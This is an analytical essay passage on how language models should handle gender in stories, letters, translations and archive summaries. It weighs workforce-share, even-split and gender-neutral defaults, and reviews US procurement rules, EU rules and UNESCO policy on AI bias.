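Matching the gender proportions in the corpus suits a linguist who wants to know what the text contains, and it saves the developer work. But those proportions are based on mentions of surgeons rather than individual surgeons, and one famous man can account for thousands of mentions. Adding Victorian memoirs would lower women's share of the mentions even if their share of the profession stayed the same.

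Matching the profession's actual gender split serves readers who treat stories as information, such as a student choosing a specialty. But that split reflects decisions that hospitals and medical schools made decades ago. According to Data USA, female surgeons are on average 41.8 years old and male surgeons 48.7, so women are probably more common among younger surgeons. A story about a surgeon close to retirement would then need a different target from one about a junior colleague. Three in four readers would also get a story about a male surgeon, so a girl who reads only one story would probably read about a man.

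An even split suits readers who want to imagine themselves in the job, because it gives girls and boys a surgeon of their own gender equally often. It would mislead readers who took the stories as a survey, and it hides the imbalance that campaigners for women in surgery want people to notice. A developer who applied it to every job would also write half of all preschool and kindergarten teachers as men, although women hold 97.1% of those jobs in the BLS table. What counts as equal also depends on the list of categories, since adding nonbinary people as a third equal category would reduce the number of women from 50 to 33.

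Leaving out gender serves readers who would rather decide for themselves, and it doesn't exclude nonbinary people. But if readers interpret "surgeon" the way English speakers interpreted "politicians" in the 2008 experiment, many will imagine a man anyway. A long story without pronouns is also hard to write well, and in French the writer has to choose between "chirurgien" and "chirurgienne" in the first line.

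An even split is easier to defend than the workforce share for a bedtime story, because nobody uses the story as evidence about hospitals. The workforce share seems better for the publisher's 500 cases about present-day medicine, at least if the publisher wants them to be realistic. Neither figure is relevant to a letter to a real surgeon, because she has her own title.

### What engineers can settle

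The technical view is most convincing for plain errors. People who disagree about gender politics can still agree that "Dear Mr Carter" is the wrong way to open a letter to the user's aunt. This judgment is also normative, because it relies on a social convention that titles should fit people. But spelling is a convention too, and few people object that a spellchecker imposes its maker's values. A judgment can be normative without being controversial, and much of the harm in misaddressed letters comes from mistakes that few people would defend.

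Users can also supply many of the missing goals themselves by asking for a female surgeon, a neutral greeting or the title "Mrs". A tester needs no theory of gender to check whether the model complied, or whether it treats John and Jane the same.

Once a developer has picked a target, reaching it is a difficult engineering problem that could take years, even if everyone at the company agrees about values. Shrestha and Srinivasan trained three BERT-type models to a nearly equal split, but when they trained toward real-world shares, they removed only 30% to 75% of the bias. In the tests in *Controlling Distributional Bias*, prompt instructions generally failed to bring the output closer to the target, and DPO, the method of training on preferred replies described earlier, failed badly.

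The technical view does not determine what a model should write when the user expresses no preference. Whatever the model writes then is its default, and most people who ask for a story about a surgeon won't mention gender. Asking every user would be tiresome, and the developer would still have to choose which questions to ask.

The user also doesn't speak for everyone concerned. If a man asks for "Dear Sirs" in a letter to Marianne Marchesi's law firm, she has to read the letter but has had no say in how it addresses her. Consistency doesn't solve this either, because a model that makes every surgeon a man for every user is consistent.

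Some tests that seem technical also depend on judgments people disagree about. When OpenAI had GPT-4o look for "harmful stereotypes", somebody had to decide what was harmful. Even trained people can find that hard. Havens, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias*, used descriptions from a University of Edinburgh archive catalogue that five people had coded for gender bias. The coders' average agreement with each other was 0.43, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, both for stereotypes and for omissions, where a description leaves out a person's identity or contribution.

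Havens and colleagues trained a program on the combined labels of five annotators, and it matched those labels on stereotypes with a score of about 0.84. The combined labels apparently included almost everything that any one of the five had marked, which was a decision about whose opinion counts. The program learned to reproduce the result of that decision, so its score doesn't show that it identifies stereotypes better than the annotators did.

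### Novels, translations and "Mrs"

Suppose a novelist asks for a letter from one doctor to another in a book set in 1890. "Dear Sir" is the right opening, and "Dear colleague", chosen to be inclusive, would be wrong. The technical view works well here because the user has specified the period to match. Zheng and colleagues would agree, since they treat historical reconstruction as a separate purpose from writing about the present. The model still needs accurate knowledge of the period, and there is a risk of error because current models tend to exaggerate the past. It would also need to account for the few women practising medicine by then, since a letter to one of them would more likely have begun "Dear Madam".

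Translation is harder, because the missing information concerns a real person. A Turkish writer can refer to a surgeon as "o", which means either "he" or "she", and an English translator who wants an ordinary singular pronoun has to pick one. Suppose that 25.9% of the surgeons in such sentences are women, as in the United States. A program that always writes "he" will be right 74.1% of the time, and all of its mistakes will be about women. One that matches the workforce by writing "she" at random in 25.9% of cases will be right in

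0.741² + 0.259² ≈ 0.62

of them, or 62%. Matching the workforce therefore makes the program less accurate than assuming that every surgeon is a man. If accuracy is the only goal, the program should follow the stereotype every time.

A better rule is to add nothing that the original leaves out. The program can write "they", show both versions or ask who the surgeon is. Google Translate began showing both versions of some Turkish phrases in 2018. This rule comes from the ordinary ethics of translation and hardly depends on a view about women's work. It is less useful for a 300-page novel, where showing two versions of each sentence is impractical, or in French, where the masculine noun would reopen the dispute about masculine generics.

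A user who asks for "Mrs" in a letter to her mother-in-law should get it. But suppose the user wants "Mrs" for a colleague, and the model can see that the colleague signs her emails "Ms Helen Carter". The model can't both follow the request and address the colleague accurately. It could mention the signature once and then use whichever title the user chooses. This is sensible, but it isn't neutral, because it lets the user decide someone else's title.

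### When the sexist wording is the evidence

Archives raise a different problem. Havens and colleagues worked with a catalogue of descriptions that archivists had written over many years for letters, photographs and other records. According to one entry, Dr Susan Binnie Anderson (1898–1975) found it hard to keep her medical career going as "a young married woman with two small children", and her attempts to return full-time did not succeed.

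Havens and colleagues point out that the entry seems to assume that marriage and motherhood naturally end a woman's career. They also note that it leaves out whether the society she lived in made it difficult to combine them with work. Nor does it mention whether her husband had similar trouble. Readers will disagree about whether this is bias or a fair summary of her life. The entry contains no insult, and replacing individual words wouldn't help, because the possible bias lies in what the archivist chose to explain.

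Havens and colleagues argue that developers who try to remove all such bias also remove the chance to study it as history. A researcher studying how archivists wrote about women doctors needs the old entries, including their awkward assumptions. Havens and colleagues therefore built programs that mark possible bias in a description and leave the text unchanged. They also avoided pretrained language models, which would have brought in biases from other text and made it hard to tell which biases came from the catalogue.

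This argument is strong against silently rewriting a record but weaker against correcting an assistant. A library can keep all its letters from the 1890s while ChatGPT addresses a surgeon correctly. Leaving those letters out of a model's training text doesn't destroy them either, although a historian who uses the model to explore the period will learn less.

The two uses overlap when someone asks an assistant to summarize the archive. A summary that changed "lady doctor" to "doctor" would be more respectful by present standards but would mislead a historian of women in medicine. One that repeated "mistress" for an artist's partner, as a catalogue entry about Picasso does, would keep a description she never chose. The assistant can quote the old words, give their date and use its own words for everything else. Catalogues can similarly add a dated revision and keep the first version.

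Havens and colleagues add that a correction can help one community while harming another, because people react differently to the same words. They mention "queer", which some people use proudly and others still find offensive. An archive that replaced the word everywhere would avoid offending the second group but would also erase the first group's name for itself.

### Who decides at present

Developers make most of these decisions, and their published principles are general. Neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's first constitution for Claude specifies, for example, what share of the surgeons in stories should be women. Under the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, the assistant should take an objective point of view by default and should not steer users toward an agenda of its own. Anthropic's constitution, published in 2023, drew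 on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Its principles included preferring the least racist and sexist reply, and the reply that most encouraged freedom, equality and "a sense of brotherhood". The word "brotherhood" is a masculine generic carried over from the 1948 declaration.

The American government has taken a position through its purchasing rules, which start from the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. Under the order, language models that federal agencies buy must be truthful and prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and they must be neutral tools that don't favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into the output, unless the user prompts those judgments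 or can readily see them. The order also attributes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" to DEI, in a passage that *AI Meets DEI* quotes.

The order treats action and inaction differently when applied to the 100 stories. A developer who trained a model to make half of its surgeons women might well have to explain this as a deliberate ideological judgment. If a model made all of them men because it had learned this from its training text, its developer would not have intended anything. Read literally, the neutrality principle therefore restricts the second developer less. The truthfulness principle wouldn't cover the all-male stories either, since it concerns requests for facts or analysis, not fiction.

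The rules for carrying out the order are milder than its title suggests. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued them in December 2025 in a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) noted that the memo used "woke" only when citing the order's name and read more like the government's treatment of high-risk contracts. Vendors must supply documents on training, risks and benchmark scores for accuracy and bias, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies, and the memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objected that the memo lets vendors evaluate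 themselves and hardly scrutinizes existing contracts.

In autumn 2026 the order was still in force, but agencies were applying it differently. The General Services Administration, which writes purchasing rules for much of the government, issued a contract clause that became mandatory on 19 October. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that the agency had cut its list of "unbiased AI principles" after two rounds of public comment. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity. They must still provide documents and test methods related to the principles on request, and the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but said she didn't know what that phrase meant.

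The Pentagon kept more of the original language. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes a 20 October memo that calls compliance with the White House's directives mandatory. The memo includes templates that officials can adapt to each purchase when writing the principles into contracts.

McSherry's complaint applies to the surgeon too. Some officials would call an even split unsolicited ideological content. Others would object to a story with a nonbinary surgeon, or to one in which every woman on the ward is a nurse. A vendor can't tell in advance which of these would cause trouble, so its safest course may be to favor stories that state no gender.

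European and international bodies lean toward correction. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will require developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to examine their training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and to take measures against them. This requirement doesn't cover systems that write bedtime stories. The European Parliament has had guidelines on gender-neutral language for its own documents since 2008. Under UNESCO's non-binding *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its member states adopted in 2021, governments should keep gender stereotypes out of AI systems and remedy any they find.

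The people who hold these positions disagree less than their speeches might suggest. All of them condemn discrimination, and none would defend using "Mr" for someone known to be a woman. They disagree about whether a developer repairs an injustice or distorts the truth by deliberately making a model portray surgeons as women more often than they are in the workforce. A company that sells the same model in the United States and the European Union has to choose a default it can defend in both.

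### The charge of imposed values

Opposing sides accuse each other of using correction to impose their values. The American order makes this charge against DEI and lists "transgenderism" among the ideas to be kept out of AI. Hafner wants models to encode "a nuanced and inclusive vision of gender" and regards the binary view in current models as the imposition. Both call for developers to change what models write about gender, but in nearly opposite directions.

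Scale is the strongest reason to take the charge seriously. A few companies write defaults for more than a billion people, whereas a newspaper that changes its style guide affects its own readers, who can buy another paper. Many of the companies' users live in countries where arguments about gender took a different course, and they seldom know that anyone chose the default. Correction can also lock in the values of its own time, just as old text does. Havens and colleagues mention replacing "transsexual" with "transgender". If a model rewrote every text this way in 2026, its output might look as dated in 2050 as "Dear Sirs" does now.

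The usual reply is that leaving the output uncorrected is also a normative choice. For an assistant, it isn't clear what uncorrected output would be, because post-training always follows somebody's idea of a good reply. Before that, the developer decided which books to include in the training data and how many times. Using greedy decoding is also a choice, even if the developer doesn't alter the output afterward, and it can turn a slim majority for "Dear Sir" into the greeting on every letter.

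This reply refutes the idea that an uncorrected model is neutral. It doesn't show that every correction is justified, though its supporters sometimes write as if it did. If every default favors somebody, so does an even split, and its defenders must justify it just as defenders of the workforce share must justify theirs. There is also a reasonable case for restraint on questions that divide the public, such as whether a hospital leaflet should refer to "women" or to "anyone with a uterus". On such questions, a developer could follow the user's wording while still correcting "Dear Sir".

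The opponents come close to agreeing on disclosure. Zheng and colleagues want anyone who measures a model against a target to state and defend that target. The American order forbids hidden ideological judgments but exempts those the user can readily see. A developer might satisfy both by publishing its defaults, such as an even split of men and women in stories about unnamed professionals unless the user asks otherwise. It is uncertain whether an American contracting officer would accept that as "readily accessible". Critics could still attack the choice as too progressive or too binary, but they would no longer have to infer it from hundreds of stories.
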